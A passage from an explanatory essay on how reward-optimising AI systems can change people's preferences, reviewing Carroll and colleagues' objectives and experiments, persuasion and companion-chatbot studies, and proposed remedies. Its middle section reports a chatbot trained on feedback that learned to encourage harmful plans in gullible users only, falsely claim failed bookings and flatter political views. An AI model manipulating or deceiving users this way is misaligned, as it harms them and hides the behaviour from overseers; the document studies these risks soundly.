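| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
| 10 steps | 100 | 800 |

The first exposure subtracts 100 from the total, because Bob still hates it when he sees it, but each later one adds 100. Over any horizon longer than two steps, the best policy is to convert Bob and keep him converted. This is true even if nobody asks for it, because Bob's tastes are part of the system's environment and changing them raises the total.

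Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning have a similar objective. They usually maximise engagement, such as clicks, and each click depends on the user's preferences at that moment.

An economist might object to adding the two Bobs' scores. Von Weizsäcker argued that scores based on different tastes have no common unit, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that real-time reward depends on comparing them. They also point out that if Bob exaggerated, scoring his conversion at −10,000 to prevent it, the believer could raise his own scores in reply, and so on without end. The lack of a common unit is a good reason not to treat the total as a measure of Bob's welfare. But a recommender could still convert him, because it can add up clicks whether or not they mean the same thing before and after his conversion.

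The same numbers can describe influence that many people would welcome. Carroll and colleagues apply them to the case of Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. She doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once she is energised she is glad that it does. The reward structure is identical in both cases, so we can't tell from the rewards alone that converting Bob is wrong and nudging Diana is right.

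### Changing tastes by blocking options

A system can also change what people want by changing what they can get. Carroll and colleagues imagine a robot that helps someone play a cooking game. A finished dish needs three onions and one plate. The player gets θ points of enjoyment for each onion she delivers and 1 − θ for each plate, on top of the points for the dish. She comes to like whatever she does, as each onion moves θ halfway to 1 and each plate halves θ.

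Suppose she starts with θ at 0, so she enjoys only plates. A dish then gives her 1 point of enjoyment, but it would give her 3 if she enjoyed only onions. A robot that maximises real-time reward therefore has a reason to stand in front of the plates until she gives up and delivers onions instead. After she delivers three onions, θ is 0.875.

Her case differs slightly from the fox's because she would acquire the taste by habit. But the robot would have determined which habit she formed by controlling what she could reach. It would block the plates because doing so raises its score, whereas nobody put the grapes out of reach to change the fox's mind.

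### Scoring everything by initial preferences

Engineers could instead score every step by the preferences the person had at the start:

Σ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ; θ₀).

Carroll and colleagues think one common method can work this way. Engineers first learn a reward model, then train a system to maximise it over many steps. The method looks safe because the system seems to have no incentive to change preferences that don't affect its score. If Bob starts as he is now, the system does leave his preferences alone.

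If Bob starts as a believer, however, the best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. Even if he recovers by chance and comes to hate them, the system still scores each exposure at the believer's 100, so it will convert him back. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. In Gothenburg, the equivalent would be letting the opinions of 2012 decide about the road charge forever.

In their less fanciful case, engineers fit a reward model to Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot and currently approves of some unhealthy ways of thinking. A chatbot trained to satisfy that model over many conversations may encourage these ways of thinking, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Retraining would not help if months of encouragement had kept him approving of them. In the cooking game, a robot with this objective would keep the player away from onions so that she never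 learned to like them.

Optimizing this objective can also move people away from the preferences it uses. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet. His AI assistant can motivate him to become one, which scores well by that ambition, but once he is a poet he dislikes the life. The assistant would keep encouraging him, even though each step loses 10 points by his new preferences.

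### Influence incentives and side effects

To say that a system has influenced someone, we need a baseline for how her preferences would have developed without it. Carroll and colleagues use a system that always does nothing as the baseline. By their definition, an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy for that objective makes the probabilities of her future cognitive states differ from this baseline. It isn't always obvious what doing nothing would mean, since a video site could show a blank page, random videos or the newest ones, and each might affect its users differently.

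The definition is meant to include accidental influence. Suppose engineers reward a system only for behaving as randomly as possible. Its random behaviour may still change the people around it, so by this definition there is an incentive for influence, even though changing people does not increase the system's reward.

We can separate the two kinds of influence by asking how well each policy would score if the person's preferences stayed fixed. If Bob could never become a believer, showing him conspiracy theories would lower the score by 100 every time. That policy scores well only because it changes him, so training rewards the influence. The random system would score the same whether or not anyone changed, so its influence is a side effect.

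### Why neither long nor short horizons are safe

Bob's case suggests that longer horizons make influence more worthwhile, and Carroll and colleagues prove this for a class of simple cases. The person has two possible cognitive states, θ₀ at the start and θ₁ after the system takes a particular action. Nothing happens by chance, the process has finitely many states, and the change is permanent. Let *r̄* be the average real-time reward per step over an endless run. Their theorem says that if some policy π satisfies

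*r̄*(π, *s*′, θ₁) − max *r̄*(π₀, *s*₀, θ₀) > ε,

then real-time reward creates an incentive for influence once the horizon is long enough. Here *s*₀ is the starting state, *s*′ is the state just after the change, π₀ ranges over all policies that never cause it, and ε is a positive number. In words, if the system can earn more per step from the changed person than it could ever earn from the unchanged one, then a system that plans far enough ahead does best by changing her.

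The theorem holds because changing someone loses a fixed amount of reward, while the benefit grows with time. Suppose Bob's conversion were permanent. The first exposure would leave the system 110 points behind, and each later step would gain it 90, so it would be ahead by the third step. If the believer's reward were only 11 instead of 100, the system would gain 1 point a step and need at least 112 steps to come out ahead.

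The theorem is about the best policy, which training may not find. It also doesn't establish whether the influence is bad, since a system that teaches a boy to love reading could satisfy the same condition.

Carroll and colleagues use clickbait to show why it isn't enough for engineers to keep horizons short. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user who trusts a site gives it 5 clicks a day for news and 8 for clickbait, but that one day of clickbait permanently destroys her trust. After that, she gives it 1 click a day for news and 2 for clickbait. A system that looks only one day ahead chooses clickbait every day and gets 26 clicks in ten days, when news every day would have brought 50. A system that looks two days ahead would start with news.

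The one-day system gains nothing from the user's disillusionment and would get more clicks if she kept her trust, so its influence on her is a side effect. A system with a short horizon has no reason to change someone for later gain, but it can still change her by accident.

A system that looks only one step ahead can also be rewarded for influencing a person if the person gives the score after the influence has worked. Suppose Bob watches one conspiracy video, becomes a believer and then rates it. He gives it 100, compared with 10 for doing nothing, so the system would show it to him. Carroll and colleagues think the standard way of training chatbots on human feedback is similar, because people judge an answer after reading it. A chatbot may get high ratings by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

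YouTube tried longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and Carroll and colleagues report that the test succeeded. They warn that a longer horizon could also let a system learn to instill addictive habits in users, a strategy that takes time to work. In 2024, they considered it an open question whether recommenders in use had learned such harmful strategies.

### Experiments on simulated users

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) tests both kinds of recommender on simulated users. A little like the fox, these users move at each step towards preferences they expect the recommender to satisfy more easily, while giving some weight to what they already like. Users with certain tastes are also made to choose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving users towards those tastes.

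One recommender maximised engagement at the current step, and the other learned to maximise it over the long term. The table gives the total score of the items users chose under each of three sets of preferences, averaged over 1,000 runs.

| Recommender | Users' preferences at the time | Their initial preferences | Preferences they would have had with random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current step only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
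| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |

The long-term recommender got 31% more engagement, but its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by users' initial preferences. It drove users who started with similar tastes toward the same narrow range of preferences. The short-term recommender pushed them less strongly in the same direction, as a side effect of giving them what they wanted at each step.

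This shows that training can lead a system to find and exploit an incentive to influence users' preferences, but not how often this happens in practice. The researchers chose a setting that rewarded such influence, and they could measure preferences exactly only because they had programmed the simulated users.

Two years later, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on a language model in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that its developer had already trained to behave safely. In each round, other language models played users and gave its replies a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers then trained the chatbot to produce more of what users had liked, and repeated the process with the new version.

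They used four settings:

- In therapy conversations, users wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and liked replies that supported them. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- When its tool for booking tickets failed, it learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to talk users out of the trip.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more of them went ahead.
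- When users asked about politics, it learned to agree strongly with whatever they seemed to think, however extreme.

These habits appeared within a few rounds. The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, so the chatbot did not need a long horizon to learn them.

At first, all the users rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore ran a version in which most users preferred good advice. The chatbot saw a short description of each user, which hinted that the user was either independent or gullible and too reliant on their therapist. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful plans while behaving properly with everyone else. This scored better than treating everyone well, because it gained approval from the gullible users without losing any from the others. A developer who checked a random sample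 of conversations might see nothing wrong.

Training clearly rewarded this influence, but little of it involved changing preferences. The therapy users already wanted to do the harmful thing, and the chatbot supported that desire, much as Charlie's chatbot might. The booking users acquired a false belief. In the smoking case, the chatbot changed users' behaviour by controlling what information they had. The researchers had programmed those who went ahead to enjoy it and give higher ratings afterwards, a set-up they call unrealistic. Since the users were language models, the experiment is evidence of how training affects a chatbot, but it doesn't show how a chatbot would affect people.

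### Persuading people

The evidence is stronger that language models can change people's minds when persuasion is their task. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The canvassers shifted people's attitudes by 6.9 percentage points. The AI shifted them by 5.9 points more (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 7.5), so its effect was nearly twice as large. The AI was also better at raising real money for charity.

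An attitude towards a cause depends on beliefs as well as preferences. Someone may warm to a charity because she learns that it saves more lives than she thought, or because she comes to care more about the people it helps. The researchers asked people to rate their conversation partner on seven ways of encouraging donations. Two of these, giving information about the issue and about the effect of a gift, would work mainly through beliefs. Others, such as stirring up emotion or telling someone that she is generous, might change what she wants. Observing a donation isn't enough to tell whether the donor's beliefs or preferences changed.

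It is also uncertain how long such changes last. Earlier field experiments cited in the same paper found that long conversations with canvassers can durably shift political attitudes. That makes a lasting effect from AI plausible, but a larger initial effect does not necessarily fade more slowly.

Systems can also influence people without arguing with them. Kanwal and Tran describe an experiment in which researchers placed simple automated agents in a network of people. The agents encouraged cooperation only between particular pairs, but cooperation rose across the whole network. People may have come to care more about each other, or they may just have met more people willing to cooperate.

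### Choosing between a person and a chatbot

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about preferences. In two experiments, one using GPT-4o and the other Claude Opus 4.6, participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with a person or an AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other, so some got their choice and others didn't. After exchanging messages for five minutes, participants said whom they would choose in future. After exclusions, 529 people had talked to an AI and 415 had told their story to another person.

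Participants rated the AI's support above a person's only if they had chosen the AI. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it later, whether or not they had wanted it at first.

Some participants were like the fox, since they wanted to talk to a person and couldn't. If they had been the only ones to move towards the AI, they might have been adapting to what they could get. But people who had asked for the AI and got it moved the same way, so the experience of talking to it seems a better explanation.

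That experience may have changed their beliefs rather than their preferences. Before the conversations, participants expected people to be more supportive than an AI but also more judgemental, and both expectations predicted whom they chose. Someone who finds a chatbot more sympathetic than she expected may choose it next time even though she still wants the same things from a listener.

Shi and colleagues also ran a longer study with OpenAI, which asked 981 people to talk to an AI for five minutes a day for 28 days. Their preferences shifted towards AI and away from people, but only when the conversations turned personal. This suggests that familiarity alone doesn't explain the shift, since people who discussed impersonal topics used the chatbot too. The result is consistent with people discovering what it was like to confide in an AI, though they may also have acquired a taste for it. The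 study doesn't show whether the shift would last if they stopped using the chatbot.

In the two short experiments, the researchers told the AI to be supportive and empathetic, but did not reward it for getting people to return. Any shift towards AI was therefore a side effect of the experiment, although the models' earlier training may have taught them to please people. Commercial training could encourage such a shift. If personal conversations make people return, a company that trains its chatbot on repeat use will reward it for making conversations personal, even if nobody there intends to draw users away from their friends.

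### Months of use

Studies of long-term chatbot use have mostly measured dependence rather than preferences. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a randomised study, defined emotional dependence as distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. It measured problematic use separately, as excessive and compulsive use that leads to harm. Someone could score highly on both and still wish she spent her evenings with friends, as a smoker may crave a cigarette and wish she didn't. Her dependence would then be evidence that the chatbot doesn't serve her preferences, at least if her meta-preferences count.

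*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reviews earlier research, which had mixed results. In one study, 118 people had seven five-minute conversations over three weeks with Mitsuku, a chatbot that predates current language models, and did not come to see it as a friend. Other research found that people who spent longer talking to a chatbot were lonelier, socialised less and were more dependent on it, although these associations were small. Loneliness may also lead people to talk to chatbots for longer, so the findings don't show that chatbots made people lonelier.

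*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed people over time but has the same difficulty. It found that each additional unit of interaction intensity at the start was associated with 1.95 times the odds of still using the chatbot at follow-up, or about a 66% chance for someone who would otherwise have had an even chance. Neither using the chatbot for companionship nor confiding in it significantly predicted continued use, but people who used it more for companionship at the start did interact with it more intensively later.

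Intensive use may have given people a taste for the chatbot, or they may have used it intensively because they already liked it.

To find out whether training on engagement changes what people want, researchers could train two versions of a chatbot, one on how users rate each answer and one on whether users come back. They could randomly assign people to one version or to no chatbot, and ask them every week whether they would rather confide in a person or an AI, and what they expect from each. Then they could take the chatbots away for a month and ask again. If users of the second version shifted more towards confiding in AI than the other groups, without expecting anything better from it, and the shift lasted after the chatbot was taken away, that would be good evidence that training had rewarded a lasting change in preferences.

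## Which preferences an AI system should serve

Suppose researchers ran that experiment and found that training a chatbot on return visits does make people prefer confiding in an AI. The chatbot's developer would still have to decide whether to serve users' original preference for talking to a friend or the preference for confiding in an AI that they had a year later.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives the developer could choose, several of which resemble the standards an economist could use when advising a city on a road charge. They assume the developer already knows every version of a person that the system could bring about, and how each version would score each action, so none of the difficulties come from a lack of data.

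| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What it rewards | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | The person at each step | Pleasing her at the time, even after the system has changed her | Changing her can raise the score |
| Final | The person at the end, judging every step | Reaching an end from which she approves of the rest | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial | The person at the start | Carrying out her first wishes | It can lock in wishes she would have outgrown |
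| Natural-course | The person she would have been at each step without the system | Serving views she would have reached anyway | It can't improve on that course, and may still push her off it |
| Constrained | The person at each step, if the system leaves the course of her preferences unchanged | Pleasing her without influencing her | Often the only option left is to do nothing |
| Short-sighted | The person now, for one step | Immediate satisfaction | It ignores later harm and rules out long plans |
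| Privileged | One version, which the developer picks | Carrying out that version's wishes | The developer may pick badly |
| No worse than inaction | Every version the system could bring about | Changes that no version opposes | A single version can block everything |

Carroll and colleagues point out that the current objective can go wrong even when every version of a person agrees about what is best. Suppose a viewer gets 10 points from a documentary and 5 from a quiz. Documentaries don't change her, but one quiz would make her more excitable, and she would then get 100 points from a documentary and 50 from a quiz. Both versions of her would rate three evenings of documentaries highest. But the current objective scores each evening by her feelings at the time, so three documentaries total 30, a quiz followed by two documentaries totals 205, and a system with this objective would start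 with the quiz.

The natural-course objective scores each step by every version the person might have been by then, weighted by how likely that version was without the system:

Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | inaction) *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ; θ).

If Bob would never have become a conspiracy theorist on his own, showing him the content scores −100 every time, so the system has no reason to convert him. But if there was a 40% chance that he would have become one anyway, showing the content scores −20 on average and doing nothing scores −34, so the system should show it. Showing the content scores higher whenever that chance is above about 35%.

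A developer who privileges one version of a person can choose a hypothetical one. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed serving what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to who they wish to be. But nobody can collect ratings from these hypothetical people, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that engineers could infer their ratings by correcting the biases in ordinary feedback.

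Carroll and colleagues propose the last rule in the table. A policy passes if no version of the person would give it a lower total than doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that it can't improve for one version without making it worse for another. Over three steps, Bob as he is now gives doing nothing a total of 30 and a plan with one conspiracy video −80, so he blocks the plan. Bob as a believer prefers the plan, at −100 against −300 for doing nothing, but both versions must accept it. A more persuasive system may have fewer permissible actions, because it could bring about more versions of the person and each one has a veto.

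Agreement between versions also doesn't guarantee a good outcome for the person. In another of their examples, which they admit is somewhat implausible, a man wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one less than his target. His assistant can frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three and so drinks two. By his original preferences this scores 0, up from −1, because he gets the amount he wanted. The more frightened versions also prefer two units to one, so the rule permits the assistant to frighten him. Yet the frightened man scores his own day at −5, because he worries constantly and still misses his target.

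### Derek, the unhappy poet

Most people would side with Bob's present self. Derek is a harder case, since he wants above all to be a poet but would hate a poet's life. Carroll and colleagues work out the best policy for both men under each objective.

| Objective | Bob, starting as he is now | Derek, starting with his ambition |
|---|---|---|
| Current | Convert him | Leave him alone |
| Final | Convert him | Keep him writing until the last step, then stop |
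| Initial | Leave him alone | Make him a poet |
| Natural-course | Leave him alone | Make him a poet |
| Constrained | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| Short-sighted | Leave him alone | Make him a poet |
| Privileged | Depends on the version | Depends on the version |
| No worse than inaction | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

The initial objective ignores what a person would come to think, which protects Bob but harms Derek. The natural-course objective is no better for Derek. Without the assistant, he would have gone on dreaming of poetry, so this objective scores every miserable day by the preferences he would still have had.

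Under the final objective, the assistant keeps Derek writing for as long as possible, then stops encouraging him just early enough for his ambition to return before he gives his score. By then he longs to be a poet again, so he approves of all the years he spent as one, even though he hated them at the time.

A developer could get both cases right by prioritizing the preferences Bob has now and those Derek would have after becoming a poet. But this favors the earlier self in one case and the later self in the other, and the objective contains no reason for the difference. The constrained objective and the no-worse-than-inaction rule avoid this choice, but only by doing nothing for either man.

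Even doing nothing for Derek is debatable. Carroll and colleagues judge it acceptable but allow that readers may disagree. Derek's ambition doesn't depend on expecting to be happy. Someone who cares more about writing good poems than about enjoying his days could reasonably complain if an assistant never encouraged him.

### Bob's numbers with a different story

Suppose a warehouse worker wanted to train as an electrician. Her employer never offered training, and after fifteen years she has stopped wanting it. Then a new manager opens a training scheme, and the company gives its staff an AI assistant. Her old wish comes back if the assistant encourages her to apply, but fades again if the encouragement stops.

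We can give her the same scores as Bob, with encouragement in place of the conspiracy content. She now hates being encouraged because, like the fox, she has come to despise what she couldn't have. If her wish were restored, she would welcome encouragement and hate silence.

Many people who wanted the system to leave Bob alone would want the assistant to encourage her, at least gently. But Bob's column in the table applies to her unchanged. None of the objectives would revive her wish without also converting Bob, so protecting him means leaving her as fifteen years without training have made her. Even if mentioning the scheme made her only one point worse off, her present self would block it under the no-worse-than-inaction rule, because she sees no benefit to offset the loss.

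(The manager's scheme is important to the example. If there were still no training, reviving her wish would leave her like Elster's industrial workers, who wanted more and couldn't get it.)

Carroll and colleagues raise the same problem with Bob and Diana, the tired woman with the AI trainer. If a single system served both Bob and the worker and received only the states, actions, probabilities and scores, it would get identical descriptions of the two. It would have to treat them the same way, so it would treat one of them badly. A more elaborate formula wouldn't help, because it would also return the same answer for the same inputs.

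A critic could reply that the descriptions are incomplete, because Bob's story involves false beliefs and the worker's involves a lost opportunity. Carroll and colleagues accept that more information could separate such cases, but they doubt that engineers will manage to record everything relevant or get it from people as scores.

A developer who knew how to treat both Bob and the worker could write that down as a reward function. Carroll and colleagues prove that, for any rule *U* that scores a whole course of events, an ordinary decision process with one fixed reward function has the same best policies. In their construction, each state is a complete record of everything so far, and the reward is zero until the last step, when it equals *U*(record). Because this works for any *U*, the theorem doesn't help a developer choose one.

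The record also begins when the developer switches the system on, so it leaves out the worker's fifteen years without training. The developer could add the worker's employment history to the starting state, but would then have to decide which histories make a preference count for less. Elster, Khader and Dorsey disagree about this.

### A baseline that starts too late

The constrained and natural-course objectives both depend on how someone's preferences would have developed without the AI system. Without the assistant, the worker would have stayed uninterested in training, so one conversation with it counts as influence on her, while everything her employer did before counts as part of the natural course of her preferences.

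This is the right comparison for finding out how the assistant has affected her, but it is a poor guide to what the assistant should do, because a rule against moving her from that course preserves whatever effects earlier institutions had on her.

In their earlier study of recommenders, Carroll and colleagues call the natural course safe rather than ideal. They measure how far a recommender has moved someone from it by comparing the score she gives the items she chose with the score she would otherwise have given them. If she gives her videos 8 points but would otherwise have given them 3, the gap is 5. They penalise the recommender for the sum of these gaps. They concede that any list of safe changes will be incomplete, so the penalty will sometimes fall on a harmless recommender.

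They use random recommendations to estimate the natural course, but the estimate depends on what someone has put in the catalogue the system draws from. If one in a thousand notices at the warehouse mentions training, a random selection will almost never revive the worker's wish, but if one in five does, the wish might revive within a week.

The developer could instead ask what the worker would have wanted if her employer had always offered training. Her loss of interest would then itself count as a departure from the baseline. But nobody has observed her under those conditions, and two developers could guess differently about what she would have wanted.

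Kanwal and Tran would let the baseline vary with the setting. For example, developers might compare an educational system with a human tutor. They concede that no intervention is an inadequate baseline when people's existing preferences reflect structural harm such as discrimination, because protecting someone's agency may then require intervening.

### Asking people how they want to change

In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) object that attempts to prevent preference shifts overlook users who welcome them. One of the two researchers, for example, dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. Ashton and Franklin want recommenders to learn what users think of their own tastes, which tastes they would like to have, and how they are willing to acquire them.

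Before showing something likely to change a user's tastes, the recommender would predict the change and ask whether she was comfortable with it. Ashton and Franklin compare this to the warnings that film ratings give viewers. The recommender could also show her what it had inferred about her, such as that she likes 1970s musicals, and let her correct it.

This could distinguish Bob from the worker, if he would refuse to become a believer and she would like to want training again. Ashton and Franklin also consider it bad when a recommender stops someone from acquiring tastes she would like to have, so they don't assume that silence is harmless.

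Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people score changes in themselves as well as the system's actions, which would add this information to the formal model. Bob might give −1,000 to becoming a believer, and the worker might give 200 to recovering her wish. The two cases would then differ mathematically. But if Bob gives his conversion 1,000 after becoming a believer, the developer still has to choose between his two scores.

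Ashton and Franklin report no experiments, and their method depends on accurate forecasts of how each recommendation will change someone. Such forecasts may be feasible. In the earlier recommender study, Carroll and colleagues trained a model on records of past choices, and it predicted preference shifts almost as well as a method given exact information about how preferences changed. But they tested it only on simulated users.

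Adaptation may also affect people's answers when they are asked which preferences they would like to have. Ashton and Franklin argue that these meta-preferences are more stable than preferences. For instance, a nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch but not her wish to be healthy. But fifteen years without training could change a worker's meta-preferences too. She may say that training is for other people and that she is glad she stopped wanting it. A recommender could also change someone's meta-preferences first and then obtain her consent, as Ashton and Franklin admit. And merely asking the worker whether she would like to want training suggests to her that she could have it, which may be enough to start reviving the wish.

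### Ignoring what a system gains by changing people

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to remove any incentive for a system to change people. Ashton and Franklin describe the method as identifying the causal path through a user's preferences and stopping the algorithm from using anything on that path as a means to an end.

Carroll and colleagues class this approach with the natural-course objective, which gives a system no reason to convert Bob if he would otherwise have stayed as he is. Unlike the constrained objective, this approach doesn't forbid the system to change him, so the system may still do so by accident. The approach is safe only if such accidents are fairly harmless, a condition that Farquhar and his co-authors call stability. Carroll and colleagues say that results from their simulated recommender suggest many real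 settings don't meet this condition.

The method also removes the assistant's reason to help the worker. If a notice about the scheme revived her wish, the assistant would still score the notice by the preferences she would have had without it. It would therefore give her new enthusiasm no weight and stop showing such notices.

### Limiting how far preferences may move

Kanwal and Tran complain that inaction always passes the no-worse-than-inaction rule, and expect the rule to recommend inaction in most real cases. Strictly, the rule excludes inaction whenever some other policy is better for one version and worse for none, but such policies may well be rare. Kanwal and Tran would have a system maximise its best estimate of a person's well-being within five limits:

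- Her immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values shouldn't conflict too much over time.
- At the end, she shouldn't be too dissatisfied with how things went.
- Her preferences shouldn't move too far from a baseline.
- The factual beliefs behind her preferences shouldn't become less accurate.
- When the system is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The limit on beliefs can distinguish Bob from the worker, because Kanwal and Tran represent beliefs separately from preferences. The system couldn't convert Bob, because that would make his beliefs less accurate, but it could tell the worker about the scheme, which would make hers more accurate. If she already knows all about the scheme and doesn't care, the limit doesn't determine whether the system should encourage her.

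To limit influence, they measure at each time *t* the gap between someone's expected preferences with the system and her expected preferences under the baseline:

Δ(*t*) = distance(expected θₜ with the system, expected θₜ under the baseline).

The sum of these gaps must stay within a budget *B*, and each gap must stay below a cap. Suppose the worker's wish for training would stay at 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 without encouragement, and encouragement raises it by 0.1 a month. The gaps over four months are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which add up to 1. If *B* is 1, her wish would have to return to its old level in the fifth month, because keeping it steady would add another 0.4. Any lasting change, even one she is glad of, eventually uses up a fixed budget.

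Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit the speed of change, but their formula limits the distance from the baseline, so it would stop a slow change as well. Comparing expected preferences can also hide influence. If a system were as likely to push a moderate voter far to the left as the same distance to the right, her expected position wouldn't change.

The remaining limits don't always help either. Bob the believer would be quite satisfied with his conversion at the end. The assistant is supposed to keep the worker's options open when it is unsure what she wants, but an adapted preference can look very certain. She turns down training every time anyone mentions it, so the assistant may not hedge.

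Kanwal and Tran sketch a framework but haven't tested it. They leave the baseline and the size of each limit for others to choose, and acknowledge that those choices involve values as well as facts.

### Following the norms of a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) argues that developers should align an AI system with norms suited to its social role and negotiated by the people it affects, rather than with anyone's preferences. A careers adviser, for example, might have a duty to tell every employee about the training scheme, explain what it involves and accept a refusal. A video service might have a duty not to present fabrications as news. These norms would protect Bob and inform the worker without anyone having to compare the scores of their different selves.

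This is a philosophical argument rather than a tested method. A related proposal, full-stack alignment, also relies on norms, roles and obligations. Kanwal and Tran criticise it for not explaining how to train a system to respect them.

Adaptation can shape norms too. A careers adviser in 1950 might have thought it responsible to steer girls away from engineering, and many of the girls might have agreed. Warehouse staff who negotiate the assistant's duties may leave out things they have stopped expecting, such as training, just as people who draw up lists of capabilities may. It would help if people from companies that do train their staff also took part.

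### Updating a system as values shift

In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) imagines that the researchers who met at Dartmouth in 1956 had succeeded in creating AI and had aligned it with the values of their time. If people still used that AI today, as widely as they use language models, it would hold back moral change. Developers could avoid this by repeating the whole alignment process whenever values shifted, but that may cost too much. Freedman instead proposes giving the system a jury that developers can renew cheaply.

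Engineers first collect comparisons from many people and fit a few basic reward functions, *v*₁ to *v*ₖ, that capture how those people differ. Each person's own reward function is then a weighted mixture:

*R* = *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*v*ₖ.

When someone asks the system a question, it produces several candidate answers. A jury of these personal reward functions ranks the answers, and a voting rule selects the winner. Later, engineers ask new people some of the original questions and estimate only their weights. Freedman cites research in which ten comparisons per person were enough.

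Freedman tested the method on simulated people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, who gave different weights to six moral concerns such as care, equality and authority. The estimated reward functions ranked 86–91% of answer pairs correctly. On a question about gender equality, each century's juries favoured a different answer. A jury drawn from all three centuries usually chose the sixteenth-century favourite under two voting rules and the twentieth-century favourite under the other two. Because Freedman set the weights by hand, the test shows that the method can detect a change in values, but it isn't evidence about how real values changed.

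Freedman also proves a bound on how far the jury can be from the current population. Suppose developers recruit new jurors each round and keep those from the last ω rounds, and that the population's values move by at most δ per round. The distance is then no more than

estimation error + sampling error + (ω − 1)δ / 2.

With five rounds of jurors and a δ of 0.02, the last term is 0.04. Keeping jurors longer makes the jury larger and reduces sampling error, but also makes the jury more out of date.

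The bound holds whether individuals changed their minds or new people replaced them, and even if the AI system changed their minds. If a recommender converted half of Bob's town to conspiracy theories, about half of a new jury would be believers, so by this measure the recommender would be tracking the town's values accurately. A project called ProgressGym, which Freedman discusses, tries instead to extrapolate where moral values are heading, but past trends also include the effects of past institutions.

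A jury could also miss a wish that has returned. The basic reward functions are learned from differences among the first group of people. If none of them wanted training, their answers would not differ on the subject, and there would be nothing to learn from. The engineers may not have asked about training either, and later jurors answer only questions from the original set.

Developers could get some warning of the system's influence by randomly assigning jurors to have access to it or not, as suggested for chatbots, and comparing the two groups. But if all the jurors had worked at the same warehouse, the comparison would not show how fifteen years without training had affected them.
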